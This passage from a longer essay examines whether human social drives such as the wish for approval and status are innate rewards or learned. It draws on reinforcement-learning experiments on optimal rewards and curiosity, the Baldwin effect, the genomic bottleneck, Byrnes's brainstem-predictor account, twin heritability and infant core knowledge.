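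Only the argument about the number of possible actions bears directly on reasoning. It applies to a learner that compares every possible sequence of actions, but successful learners don't do that. OpenAI Five made about 20,000 choices in a 45-minute game and learned to play while considering only a tiny fraction of the possible games. Tooby and Cosmides relied on the state of AI in 1992, when robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had trouble identifying and picking up soda cans. They also regarded neural networks as the latest in a long line of false hopes for general learning. That evidence is now out of date, but OpenAI Five needed thousands of years of play, so Tooby and Cosmides were right that something has to narrow the search for a learner to succeed within a lifetime. Specialised reasoning could do that, but so could intermediate rewards or advice from other people.

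Cosmides and Tooby's most direct case for specialised reasoning compares deals with threats. Suppose the harbourmaster offers the newcomer a berth if she mends the jetty. He can cheat her in one way, by taking the work and keeping the berth. If he instead threatens to take away her berth unless she mends the jetty, he can break his word in two ways. He may be bluffing and do nothing when she refuses, or he may double-cross her and take the berth after she has done the work. Cosmides and Tooby say that rules for catching cheats cannot catch bluffs, so anyone who thinks a general method learns both has to show that a child's experience is enough to learn each set of rules and when to apply it. This is a reasonable demand, but they don't show that it can't be met. As with the rules about whom to trust, whether a child's experience is enough depends on how simple the rules are when expressed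 in concepts the child already has.

The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro and the psychologist William Epstein thought the whole argument claimed too much. In *Evolutionary Theory Meets Cognitive Psychology* (1998), they held that an evolutionary approach doesn't commit psychologists to specialised processes. They thought it was useful because it helps researchers find out what a psychological mechanism is for and why it has the properties it has.

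In *Evolutionizing the Cognitive Sciences*, Tooby and Cosmides (1998) agreed with much of this, including that experiments have to settle how the mind works and that people's success at a particular task doesn't prove they have a special mechanism for it. But they objected to Shapiro and Epstein's analogy with a screwdriver, which can both drive a screw in and take it out. They replied that somebody has to decide which job to do, and whatever makes that decision must treat the jobs differently. This is a good reply to the view that a mind needs no specialisation at all. However, the person with the screwdriver chooses according to what she wants done, so the specialisation might lie entirely in her goals.

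The same reply contains a better argument about reasoning. A method that has to work everywhere can't use knowledge that helps with one subject and misleads with another. For example, beliefs and intentions explain what people do but not what rocks do. A learner that already applies these ideas only to people will understand a new neighbour much faster. This is a good reason to have such a prior, but a child might have learned it rather than inherited it.

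By the end of the exchange, the two sides were arguing mainly about how much of the mind is specialised. Tooby and Cosmides denied that all of it is, and noted that they had proposed fairly general mechanisms for judging how often things happen. Some of their evidence also fits a general learner with extra rewards. In 1992 they cited the finding that infant monkeys become attached to a cloth figure even when a different figure provides their milk. This is good evidence that food isn't a baby monkey's only reward, but it doesn't show much about how the monkey learns.

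### Searching for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made the question precise enough to test. They start with a learner, a set of rewards it might have, a range of environments it might be born into, and a fitness function F that scores a whole life. For each reward r, the learner lives out its life in environments drawn from the range, and each life produces a history h. The optimal reward is

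r* = the reward r with the highest average F(h)

The learner never sees the fitness function F and learns only from the reward r. The two may be quite different, because r only has to lead this particular learner to a life that scores well on F.

In their first experiment, called Hungry-Thirsty, the learner lives on a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another. The corners change between lives but not within one. A meal keeps hunger away for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty learner can't eat, and after a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 10% at each step.

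The researchers tried 3,240 rewards over lives of 75,000 steps. Each reward gave a value to every combination of hunger and thirst. To be fair to all of them, the researchers also varied how fast the learner updated its estimates and how often it acted at random, and used the best result for each reward. A reward that was positive for having eaten and zero otherwise did very badly. Adding a penalty for hunger could help, but many rewards that also took thirst into account did better still. These were the values of the best one:

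| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The learner was hungry nearly all the time, so the top row, which amounts to a penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty, mattered most. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst, and a penalty of 0.04 gave the best results. If the penalty was too large, the learner drank plenty but didn't eat often enough.

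The thirst penalty helps because it gives the learner feedback sooner. The first drink immediately improves its reward, like a signal after a correct step on the combination lock. Without the penalty, the learner gets no sign that water is useful until it has found water, drunk, crossed to the food and eaten before the thirst came back.

Singh and colleagues note that, given unlimited time, their learning method finds the best policy for any reward. A learner rewarded only for eating should therefore eventually have learned the value of drinking. In this world, fitness as the only reward satisfies the optimum and eventual claims but does badly on the lifetime claim. The learner could observe its fitness at every meal, so Tooby and Cosmides' argument about unobservable effects doesn't explain the result.

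Their second experiment, Boxes, separated the reward further from fitness. The same grid now held two boxes. A box stayed half open for one step after the learner opened it, and the learner could eat the food inside only during that step. After that the food escaped, and the open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. In one version, lives lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes held no food until step 10,000, so for the first half of its life nothing the learner did could increase its fitness.

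Out of 54,000 rewards, the best one for that version reduced the penalty for hunger from 0.05 to 0.01 whenever a box was half open, so the learner practised opening empty boxes. When food appeared, it began to eat at close to its full rate, running back and forth between the two boxes. A learner with a reward based only on fitness had learned nothing useful by then.

In both experiments, the best reward captured what was the same in every life, such as the need for water or the usefulness of opening boxes. The learner still had to find out where things were. Similarly, evolution might have made exclusion painful for everybody, since being excluded is bad almost anywhere, but the newcomer to the fishing village would have to learn which family could exclude her.

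The search needs far more experience than the learner does. Trying 3,240 rewards for one life each takes 243 million steps, and the researchers ran many lives for each reward. A species can spread the search over many generations. Singh and colleagues also made the search easier by limiting it to a short list of things to reward, which already included thirst.

### Curiosity

A person who watched the learner opening empty boxes might call it curious. In an influential theory, the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals have a few primary drives, such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, and that everything else becomes rewarding because it has led to satisfying one of them. On this view, a monkey enjoys exploring because exploring has led to food in the past.

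Singh, Lewis and colleagues review the evidence against Hull in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Children explore very soon after birth, before exploring can have brought them much food or comfort. Learned rewards lose their power if the primary reward stops following them, but exploring stays rewarding even when no primary reward follows. Under some conditions, hungry rats will explore an unfamiliar place rather than eat, and they will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window.

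Curiosity is therefore probably a primary reward, which evolution supplied because animals that explored tended to leave more offspring. The artificial fish rewarded for surprise had a similar primary reward. Singh and colleagues see no sharp line between curiosity and hunger. They think rewards differ in how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to reproductive success. Eating leads to it fairly directly, drinking in Hungry-Thirsty less directly, and opening an empty box less directly still. A liking for approval could belong on the same scale, although this evidence comes from exploration, not social life.

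### Better learners need less help

If extra rewards make up for a learner's limits, a learner with fewer limits should need them less. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* with an artificial bird that searches for worms at the ends of three short corridors. There is one worm at a time, and when the bird eats it, another appears in a different corridor. The true objective is the number of worms eaten.

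The bird plans by imagining what would happen over a fixed number of future steps. From the worst position it has to look eight steps ahead before its plans include a worm. Sorg and colleagues gave it the internal reward

β₁ × (1 if it has just eaten) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The second part rewards the bird for doing something it hasn't done lately. An action repeated immediately earns nothing from this part, while one that it last took 100 steps ago earns 0.99 times β₂. The researchers searched for the best weights, β₁ and β₂, at each planning depth.

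With a planning depth of zero, the bird moved at random, so the reward made no difference. With a depth of eight or more, it could always plan its way to the worm, and no internal reward could improve on the true objective. At depths in between, the internal reward helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as looking two steps further ahead.

In a second experiment, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked but couldn't see the worm until it reached it. Nor could it remember which corridors it had already checked. The results over 200,000 steps were:

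| Bird | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Rewarded for the true objective | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Rewarded with the best internal reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| No such limits, rewarded for the true objective | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The bird rewarded only for eating worms did far worse than one that moved at random, probably because it planned with a false picture of its world and got stuck. Random movement at least brings a bird to a worm now and then. With the best internal reward, the bird got most of its worms by seeking novelty, which was weighted nearly seven times as heavily as eating (0.989 against 0.147).

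The preference for novelty partly made up for the lack of memory. A bird that prefers whatever it hasn't done lately will visit all three corridors without remembering where it has been. With this preference, it got about 65% as many worms as the bird that could keep track of the corridors it had checked.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that a learner without limits would never need a reward different from the true objective. If so, Silver and colleagues could be right that one reward is enough for an ideal learner, and evolution would still have had good reason to give real animals several. The number of rewards a person needs would then depend on how good a learner she already is.

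### How a reward can replace a prior

The connection between rewards and priors is exact in one important case. Reward shaping means adding rewards that guide a learner towards its goal. If the designer is careless, the learner may pursue the added rewards instead, like the thirsty learner that drank too often to eat. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a safe method, now called potential-based shaping. It gives every situation s a score, Φ(s), and adds

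γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the learner moves from situation s to situation s′.

Suppose the score is the number of villagers who trust the newcomer, and γ is 0.9. If the number rises from 3 to 5, she gets an extra 0.9 × 5 − 3 = 1.5. If it then falls back to 3, she gets 0.9 × 3 − 5 = −2.3. Discounting the second amount gives a total of 1.5 − 0.9 × 2.3 = −0.57. If the number had stayed at 3 for both steps, she would have got −0.3 twice, which also comes to −0.57 after discounting. So she can't gain by winning people's trust, losing it and winning it again. Over a long life, the discounted extras add up to minus her starting score whatever she does, so they can't change which policy is best.

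They can still change how quickly she finds it. In the earlier example, mending a boat led to a friendly talk, but with a step size of 0.5, the estimated value of mending was still 0 after the first time. If the friendly talk has a score of 1 and everything else has a score of 0, she gets an extra reward of 0.9 as soon as the talk begins, and that estimate rises to 0.45 the first time.

Suppose instead that she had no extra reward but started with the belief that a friendly talk is worth 1. The updating rule would again have raised the value of mending to 0.45. The two learners will go on making the same choices, because adding the score to her reward has the same effect on how the options compare as adding it to her initial estimates. An observer couldn't tell from her choices whether she was born enjoying friendly talks or expecting good things to come of them.

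In the best case, each situation's score equals its true value, and a learner that looks only one step ahead will choose as well as one that plans perfectly. But whatever set those scores must already contain most of the information the learner needed to find out.

The equivalence is exact only for rewards of this form, and the best rewards in the experiments had a different form. A bird that mistakenly believes exploring leads to worms would lose that belief with experience, but a bird with a strong taste for novelty will keep exploring even after it has nothing left to learn. Evolved rewards can therefore do lasting harm when circumstances change, as may have happened with the adults from the kibbutz.

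### No other people

Each of these simulated worlds contains a single learner with food, water, boxes or worms. The experiments therefore show that a limited learner can benefit from extra rewards, but not that rewards for approval or status would work as well. Those might work less well because other people can exploit them. Water doesn't change in response to what the learner likes, but a neighbour who notices that the newcomer loves praise can flatter her until she lends him her net.

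A social reward is also harder to build. An animal's body can signal that it is short of water, but the newcomer can enjoy approval only if something in her brain recognises it in a face, a tone of voice or an invitation. Her genes would have to specify that reward before she had met anyone.

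## How much can genes specify, and in what form?

Genes can be useful even if they specify only part of a solution, because a learner can work out the rest. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) used a deliberately extreme example to show how much this can matter.

### Twenty connections

Suppose an organism's brain has 20 possible connections, each either present or absent. Only one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations helps it reproduce, and all the others are equally useless. This is like the combination lock, except that a whole population can search for the right combination over many generations.

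Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three forms. One makes the connection, one prevents it, and one leaves it open for the organism to set during its life. In each of up to 1,000 trials, the organism sets all its open connections at random, and it keeps the right combination if it finds it. Its offspring inherit its genes but nothing it learned.

If the genes fix ten connections correctly and leave ten open, 1,024 combinations remain, and an organism guessing at random has a 62% chance of finding the right one. Finding it early also helps. Hinton and Nowlan made an organism's chance of becoming a parent proportional to 1 + 19n/1000, where n is the number of trials it has left when it succeeds. For organisms with no wrong settings, this works out as follows:

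| Connections fixed correctly | Combinations left | Chance of success in 1,000 trials | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 5 | 32,768 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 15 | 32 | almost 100% | 19.4 |
| 17 | 8 | almost 100% | 19.8 |
| 20 | 1 | 100% | 20 |

Without learning, an organism with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none, so natural selection doesn't favor it. If organisms can learn, each additional correct connection raises their average score.

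The first generation had 1,000 organisms. On average, half of an organism's genes were open, a quarter were right and a quarter were wrong. About three of the 1,000 would therefore have no wrong settings, and the chance that at least one organism would find the combination was roughly 40%. If every gene had to be fixed, a population of this size would need about 1,000 generations of random tries to produce one success.

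Over the generations, wrong settings died out and right ones spread, but many connections stayed open. Hinton and Nowlan explain that selection puts very little pressure on the last few to become fixed. An organism with three open connections needs only about eight trials to find the right settings, and fixing those three would raise its score by less than 1%. When they ran the simulation without learning, evolution never solved the problem. Even an organism born with all 20 connections right would probably not pass the full combination to its offspring, because they would get some of their genes from a parent with wrong settings.

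This tendency of learning to speed up evolution is called the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who described it in 1896. In *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, Keesing and Stork (1990) evolved artificial neural networks on a pattern recognition problem and varied how much training the networks got. The genes improved fastest with a moderate amount of learning, and slowly when the networks learned nothing or learned too much. For the same total amount of training, evolution also went faster when different networks in a generation got different amounts of it.

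The scores above suggest why too much learning slows evolution. If lives lasted a million trials, with the scoring adjusted to match, an organism with ten open connections would score 19.98 on average, almost as much as one born with the right combination. Selection would then barely favor better genes over worse ones.

The example depends on an organism recognising the right combination when it finds it. Hinton and Nowlan point out that this ability has to evolve first, and that some of today's instincts may once have been goals that an animal's ancestors had to learn to reach. This suggests that a liking for company or approval could have evolved before any inborn skill at getting them.

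The example is also a worst case, because partly correct combinations give no advantage. If they did help an organism reproduce, evolution could improve them step by step, and learning would matter less. Hinton and Nowlan admit that it is hard to say how often real problems are like theirs.

### The genomic bottleneck

The human genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain separately, though an organism with 20 connections could have a gene for each one. The genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries at most two bits, and the whole genome can hold at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, so even one bit per synapse would take more than 16,000 times what the genome can hold.

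A full list of connections would take more than one bit per synapse, because it would have to identify the neurons each synapse joins, and picking out one neuron among 10 billion takes 33 bits. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that listing the connections of the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, about 170,000 times the genome's limit. The paper calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. The tiny worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and its genome could hold a table of their connections about 2,000 times over.

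Genes must therefore specify most of the human brain by rules instead of listing each connection. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is short and can build a grid of any size. But a grid alone doesn't give an animal the ability to spin a web or a fear of foxes, so Shuvaev and colleagues asked whether short rules could also produce a useful skill.

The researchers trained an artificial network with about 600,000 connections to read handwritten digits. After about 20 passes through the training examples, it got 98% of new digits right. They then trained a much smaller network, with about 2,000 adjustable numbers, to act as its genome. Each neuron in the large network had a label, and the small network took the labels of two neurons and predicted the strength of the connection between them. The researchers rebuilt the large network from these predictions, trained it again,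 fitted the small network to the result and repeated the process.

The rebuilt network got 94% of digits right before any training of its own, from a genome 322 times smaller than the network. With a genome 1,038 times smaller, it got 79%, compared with 10% for guessing. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, accuracy fell to chance, but the network still learned faster than usual. Part of the benefit to later learning therefore came from having a good range of strengths, regardless of which connections had them.

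With the same starting point, the network learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than a network that started at random, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. But Shuvaev and colleagues report that compressed starting points helped with new tasks when the original task was more complex.

These results show that a small genome can encode a useful skill, but not that natural selection would find that genome. The researchers fitted the small network directly to connections that the large one had learned, and a parent can't write what it has learned into its genes. Hinton and Nowlan explain that this would be hard even if biology allowed it, because it would mean working backwards from a change in the brain, through development and learning, to the change in the genes that would produce it.

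The size of the genome also only loosely limits how much social knowledge genes could specify. A million simple rules about whom to trust, like the newcomer's combinations of 20 cues, would fill only about half a percent of the genome at 32 bits each. Genes could therefore encode a great many rules about people if there were some way to connect those rules to the right parts of the brain.

### How can a gene refer to something learned?

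Suppose the newcomer hears a neighbour remark that some people tie up their boats like tourists. She realises that he means her, and it hurts. To understand the remark, she had to know what a tourist is, how locals tie up their boats and how someone can insult one person by talking about people in general. She learned all of this, and another person's brain would store it in different neurons. Her genes were in place before she learned any of it, so it is hard to see how they could connect this particular thought to hurt.

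The digit network didn't have this problem, because each pixel and each possible answer had a fixed place. Sweet tastes likewise arrive along certain nerves, and genes can make use of that. But they can't make use of where a person will store the idea of a tourist, because nothing comparable fixes its location in advance.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that genes can't refer directly to learned concepts. Researchers who can inspect every number in an artificial network still struggle to find its concept of a tree. For similar reasons, Turner doubts genes could build a circuit that detects the thought of death and responds with fear. He thinks genes build fairly simple reward circuits, such as one that responds to sugar, and that people's values grow out of what those circuits reinforce. On this view, a child might begin by wanting juice, learn that a pleased parent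 is more likely to pour it, and end up caring whether people are pleased with her.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, agrees about the difficulty but thinks evolution found a way around it. In *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his online series on brain-like AI, he divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the brain. It learns from scratch, so its output is useless at first. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, two structures deep in the brain. Genes specify its circuits in detail. Some of these circuits produce reflexes, and others send primary rewards to the Learning Subsystem.

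The two parts need separate sensory circuits. A mouse has to run from a hawk the first time it sees one, but its visual cortex may not yet have learned to recognise hawks, and genes can't specify which neurons will learn to do so. Mice therefore also have a cruder visual circuit in the brainstem that makes them run when a dark shape expands overhead. A circuit like this could respond to a face, but not to the meaning of a remark about tourists.

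Byrnes thinks genes can specify a predictor whose output has a fixed place in the brain but whose inputs can come from almost anywhere in the learned part. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he uses imprinting as an example. A gosling fixes on a conspicuous object it sees between 13 and 16 hours after hatching and then follows it. The object is normally its mother, but it can be a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that during those hours, a crude detector for mother-like things trains a predictor to respond to whatever the gosling is looking at, so the genes don't have to describe the mother. The training then stops, and the predictor's output can serve as a reward for staying close. Byrnes offers this only as a plausible mechanism and says he hasn't studied imprinting in depth.

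Songbirds provide firmer evidence that a brain can attach a reward to something learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. An article in the magazine Asterisk on Byrnes's work describes neurons in the bird's brain that release dopamine, a chemical many researchers connect with reward. These neurons respond to whether a note is closer to the memorised song than expected. When the bird sings to a possible mate, its brain suppresses these error signals. Each bird learns its song from another bird, so the genes can't contain the song, but they evidently build something that rewards a match.

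### From a face to a wish for approval

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint by Byrnes, applies the idea of a predictor to human social drives. Its account starts with rough detectors in the brainstem for human faces, voices and ways of moving. When one of these detectors responds, it switches on a signal that roughly means "I am thinking about another person".

The next step is to extend these reactions to things that the detectors can't recognise. Suppose the newcomer has an innate reaction to the sight of a scuttling spider. A predictor learns which of her thoughts tend to come with that reaction. In a simple version, each thought i has an activity xᵢ and a weight wᵢ, and the predictor adds up the weighted activities. It then corrects each weight by

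wᵢ ← wᵢ + α(reaction − prediction)xᵢ

If α is 0.5 and "spider" is the only active thought, its weight rises to 0.5 the first time a spider appears, then to 0.75 and 0.875 the next two times. The word "spider" can now produce most of the reaction by itself. No gene had to specify which neurons would store the idea of a spider, because the predictor found them.

But if she was thinking about supper when the spider first appeared, supper would have gained as much weight as the spider. Byrnes therefore proposes that the brainstem also controls attention, so that the spider interrupts her thoughts of supper and the predictor learns only while she is attending to what she sees.

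The hardest step is detecting what somebody else feels. The newcomer has a predictor that learned from her own experience which thoughts accompany pleasure. It also responds when she sees a neighbour smile, because her idea of the neighbour being pleased partly overlaps with her idea of being pleased herself. Byrnes suggests that when the brainstem detects another person, it turns her attention away from the state of her own body for a fraction of a second. During that time, the predictor's output reflects how the neighbour seems to feel. If the output indicates pleasure while the signal for another person is on, the brainstem can treat this as a sign that the other person is pleased, even without information about who he is or why he is smiling.

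In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes describes a circuit that uses this sign as a reward. Roughly, its output is

importance × friendliness × the other person's apparent pleasure

where friendliness is negative for an enemy. The newcomer therefore enjoys a friend's pleasure and an enemy's distress. If she likes the harbourmaster and a neighbour equally, but meetings with the harbourmaster are twice as important to her, his smile gives her twice the reward. The friendliness value comes partly from experience, since a person who brings her good things will start to count as a friend. Byrnes expects other innate circuits to affect it as well.

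He thinks the same circuit also produces a wish to be liked. It responds most strongly when somebody turns to her, catches her eye or calls her name, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about her. So when the other person's pleasure rewards her, it is usually pleasure in her company or in something she did. Over time, she comes to want people to think well of her, even when they aren't present. The balance between this wish and ordinary compassion would depend on which situations set off the circuit most often in a person's life.

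This proposal is more definite than most accounts of social instinct because it specifies what the genes would have to build. They would need to build some detectors, a few fixed connections and control over when learning happens, but no innate idea of friendship or reputation. The learner would keep its general method and gain several extra rewards. Turner could still be right that genes never refer directly to a learned concept. But if predictors work as Byrnes describes, that wouldn't mean people's social values must grow from rewards as simple as sugar.

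The proposal is much less certain as a description of the brain. Byrnes is confident about the detectors and predictors, less confident about his account of how people read others' feelings, and calls his particular social circuits speculative and at best oversimplified. He believes his account of reading feelings partly because he can't think of another way to build most social instincts. That argument depends on his assumption that the cortex learns entirely from scratch. If the cortex begins with some structure for representing people, genes might have easier ways to connect feelings to it.

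### Evidence from cell types

If the brain is divided as Byrnes suggests, the two parts should differ in how many kinds of components they contain. A learning machine can reuse the same few kinds, while a large set of special-purpose circuits needs many. Chen and Macosko (2026) argue in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* that recent surveys of the mouse brain have found this difference.

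The surveys sorted millions of cells by which genes were active and identified thousands of types. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but these are largely the same types with modest variations. The greatest variety is in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, where small areas often have their own types. Chen and Macosko also point out that human ancestors doubled the size of their cortex in about 6 million years, which would be easier if growth mainly meant copying existing parts.

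They cite experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itching, nausea or something like the experience of social isolation. In a few human patients, stimulating the hypothalamus or midbrain produced shame, despair or extreme generosity. These cases suggest that these regions can affect complex social feelings, although an electrode may also influence distant parts of the brain.

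This evidence supports a division between repeated and specialised circuits, but it more weakly supports innate social drives, because many of the specialised cell types may have nothing to do with reward. Swallowing alone requires dozens of muscles to move in a precise sequence, coordinated with breathing. The surveys also can't show whether the cortex begins without any knowledge, since similar cells could start out with different connections. The paper has not been peer reviewed. It also isn't an independent test of Byrnes's theory, since Chen and Macosko thank him for inspiring the two-part idea and helping during the writing.

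### What heritability can show

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, replied to Turner in 2022 that findings from behavioural genetics are evidence against the view that people learn their values from simple rewards. Twin studies find that political, religious and other values are partly heritable.

Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a group that goes with differences in their genes:

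heritability = genetic variance / total variance

Identical twins share nearly all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. Doubling the difference between the two kinds of twins' correlations on a trait therefore gives a rough estimate of the trait's heritability. If identical twins had a correlation of 0.5 in how much they cared about status, and fraternal twins had a correlation of 0.3, heritability would be about 40%. The estimate assumes, among other things, that both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings.

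A result like this would show that genes affect how much people care about status. It would be good evidence that upbringing doesn't explain all the differences, but Turner's view doesn't require it to. People might inherit a stronger response to sugar or pain, a more restless temperament or a faster rate of learning, and any of these could change the values they end up with.

Genes can also act through how other people treat someone. If a village taught only red-haired children to fish, fishing skill would be heritable there, even though no gene directly affected the ability to fish. Similarly, a child with a charming smile may get more approval than others and learn to seek it.

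Heritability also doesn't capture genetic influences that everyone shares. Genes are the reason people have two legs, but most people with fewer than two lost one through accident or illness, so the heritability of the number of legs is low. If everybody had an equally strong innate wish for approval, the heritability of that wish would be zero. Heritability measures how much of the variation between people is genetic, whereas Turner and Byrnes disagree about how anybody comes to care about approval.

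### Do people have an innate drive for status?

Status is a useful test because people care about it a lot, even though its signs vary from place to place. It might come from owning a large boat in one village and from giving away fish in another. The forum post *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* argues that evolution somehow attached people's planning abilities to a concept of status that each person has to learn.

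Byrnes replies that people may not need such a concept. A boy might want to sit with the popular children at lunch and dream of being a film star at dinner without connecting the two. An innate circuit could make both ideas attractive because both involve people thinking well of him. Other participants in the discussion doubt that status is one thing and suggest that it mixes friendship, trust and admiration. One of them complains that people can explain almost any choice as status-seeking afterwards. A wish to be liked or admired is easier to test. Byrnes calls it an important part of status-seeking, possibly alongside a separate wish to be feared.

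Jacob Cannell, who also writes about AI and the brain, thinks people learn to want status because of two more general drives, curiosity and a preference for situations that leave many options open. Researchers use *empowerment* to mean an agent's ability to influence what happens next. In a world without chance, a common measure is log₂(N), where N is the number of different situations the agent can bring about within a given time. If the newcomer can bring about eight situations on her own and 64 when people are willing to help her, their goodwill raises her empowerment from 3 bits to 6.

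On Cannell's account, a baby first learns to control her arms and legs because this gives her more options. She then finds that her parents' beliefs and moods strongly affect what she can do, so she learns to influence those too. Managing her reputation is a later and more complicated form of this influence. If this is right, a general learner could become interested in status without any social reward, although it would still need more than one primary reward.

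Byrnes objects that nobody can calculate which skills will keep options open without knowing what the future will be like. Lock picks may help someone who gets locked out, but they may also get her arrested if the police search her, and a newborn knows much less than she does. Newborn bats constantly flap their arms and newborn humans don't, although flapping is of no immediate use to either. Byrnes concludes that animals have specific drives to practise what their species will need. Cannell answers that a learner only has to estimate its options from what it knows so far. He thinks bats flap and humans don't mostly because their arms are different, but allows that bats may also have some innate tendency to flap.

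Cannell also argues that innate knowledge matters less in larger brains, and estimates that a human brain does about 10,000 times as much computing as a cat's while learning. *Not so Basic Instinct* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, disputes that more learning always means less instinct, though it accepts that flexible learning can replace instinct in brains of intermediate size.

Byrnes gives several reasons for thinking that the wish to be admired is innate. Children want admiration from an early age, even when it brings them no obvious benefit. Byrnes would be more pleased to learn that the actor Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do far more for him. The wish seems to exist in every culture, but its strength varies, and some psychopaths seem to almost lack it. Byrnes would expect less variation in a learned strategy that is useful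 to everyone, such as scratching an itch with a fingernail.

None of this settles the matter. Children depend on their parents' goodwill from birth, so they have many chances to learn that it is useful. Admiration from famous people is often useful too, and someone who has learned this may enjoy being admired by them even when it brings no benefit. The variation between people could come from differences in how often admiration has benefited them.

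A better test would use the fact that learned rewards fade when nothing good follows them. If status matters only because it gives people options, they should gradually lose interest in praise from strangers who will never meet or help them. If they keep working just as hard for that praise, the wish for approval is more likely to be a primary reward. Adults would be difficult subjects, because a habit formed over 20 years could take a long time to fade.

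Twin studies could help with this question too, if they measured several motives at once. Cannell's view suggests that people with a strong inherited wish for status should also tend to be curious or to want control over things that have nothing to do with people. On Byrnes's view, the genes that affect the wish for approval could be largely separate from those that affect these other motives. Finding separate genes would count against Cannell's view, but it wouldn't be decisive, because some of those genes might affect how other people treat a child.

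The most direct evidence would come from the brain. Cannell's explanation would become much less likely if researchers found a group of cells in the hypothalamus or brainstem that changed how much an animal wanted approval without affecting its curiosity or ability to plan. Asterisk describes circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact afterwards. These are good evidence for an innate drive for company, but a mouse can want company without caring what other mice think of it.

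Researchers could also give artificial agents only Cannell's two drives, curiosity and a preference for keeping options open, put them among others who remember how they behaved, and see whether they came to care about their reputations within a human lifetime of experience. If they did, that would show that the two drives can be enough, but not that people rely on them. The artificial fish came to prefer familiar company when rewarded only for surprise, but they had no reputations to protect.

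The circuits Byrnes proposes need face and voice detectors that work before the cortex has learned what a person is. So his account also predicts that babies will respond to people in particular ways within days of birth, long before they could have learned that being liked is useful.

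## What social abilities do infants start with?

Babies turn towards face-like patterns within minutes of birth, as Byrnes's account requires. A baby who has had any time to learn may have learned early responses like this, so they don't prove that social ability is innate, though people often treat them as proof. Suppose the newcomer has a baby in the fishing village. At a year old, the baby seems to understand that his mother wants the cup she is reaching for. He may have been born ready to interpret reaching this way, or he may have learned to by watching thousands of reaches.

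### Early doesn't mean unlearned

The usual argument for innate knowledge is the poverty of the stimulus, which the linguist Noam Chomsky made famous. It goes like this:

1. Children reliably come to follow a certain rule.
2. The experience they have had fits other rules equally well.
3. A learner with no preference among those rules would often have settled on a different one.
4. So something in the child favours the right rule, and it didn't come from that experience.

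The reasoning is sound, but like the no free lunch theorem, it shows only that children have some prior, which need not be about people. The second step is also a factual claim about what children have seen and heard, and nobody has a record of that for most social abilities.

In *Innateness in Mind*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers uses "innate" to mean "unlearned". He defends the view that people have specialised innate learning mechanisms, and looks for three kinds of evidence: that natural selection would probably have favoured the ability, that it develops in a wide range of environments, and that it appears early, before there has been much chance to learn it. None of these is enough alone. For example, people everywhere know that fire burns, but they could all have learned it.

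The age at which an ability appears doesn't reliably show whether it is innate or learned. Puberty comes late but isn't learned, and Carruthers allows that some knowledge may also arrive late through maturation. Conversely, Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer found in 1980 that babies in their first three days would change how they sucked on a teat to hear their mother's voice instead of another woman's. No gene could specify that voice, so the babies must have learned it, probably in the womb.

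Babies also get a lot of experience in their first few months. A baby who is awake for eight hours a day has been awake for about 720 hours by three months. Nicole Sugden and colleagues put small cameras on babies' heads and reported in 2014 that a face was in view about a quarter of the time. At that rate, the baby has had about 180 hours of faces, more than six times as long as the artificial fish needed to learn to prefer familiar company. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is therefore much stronger for a baby a few minutes old than for a six-month-old.

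### Core knowledge

In *What Babies Know* (2022), the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke proposes that infants begin with six separate systems of "core knowledge", one each for objects, places, number, shapes, agents and social beings. On her account, these systems evolved long ago, so other animals share them. They work from a baby's first encounters with the things they represent and keep working throughout life.

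One of the two social systems represents agents, which act to reach goals, cause changes in things they touch, and take efficient routes. The other represents social beings, who pay attention to one another and share feelings, as when a baby and his mother gaze and coo at each other. Spelke thinks young infants use the systems separately and begin to see one person as both an agent and a social partner only towards the end of their first year. She thinks language plays an important part in that change.

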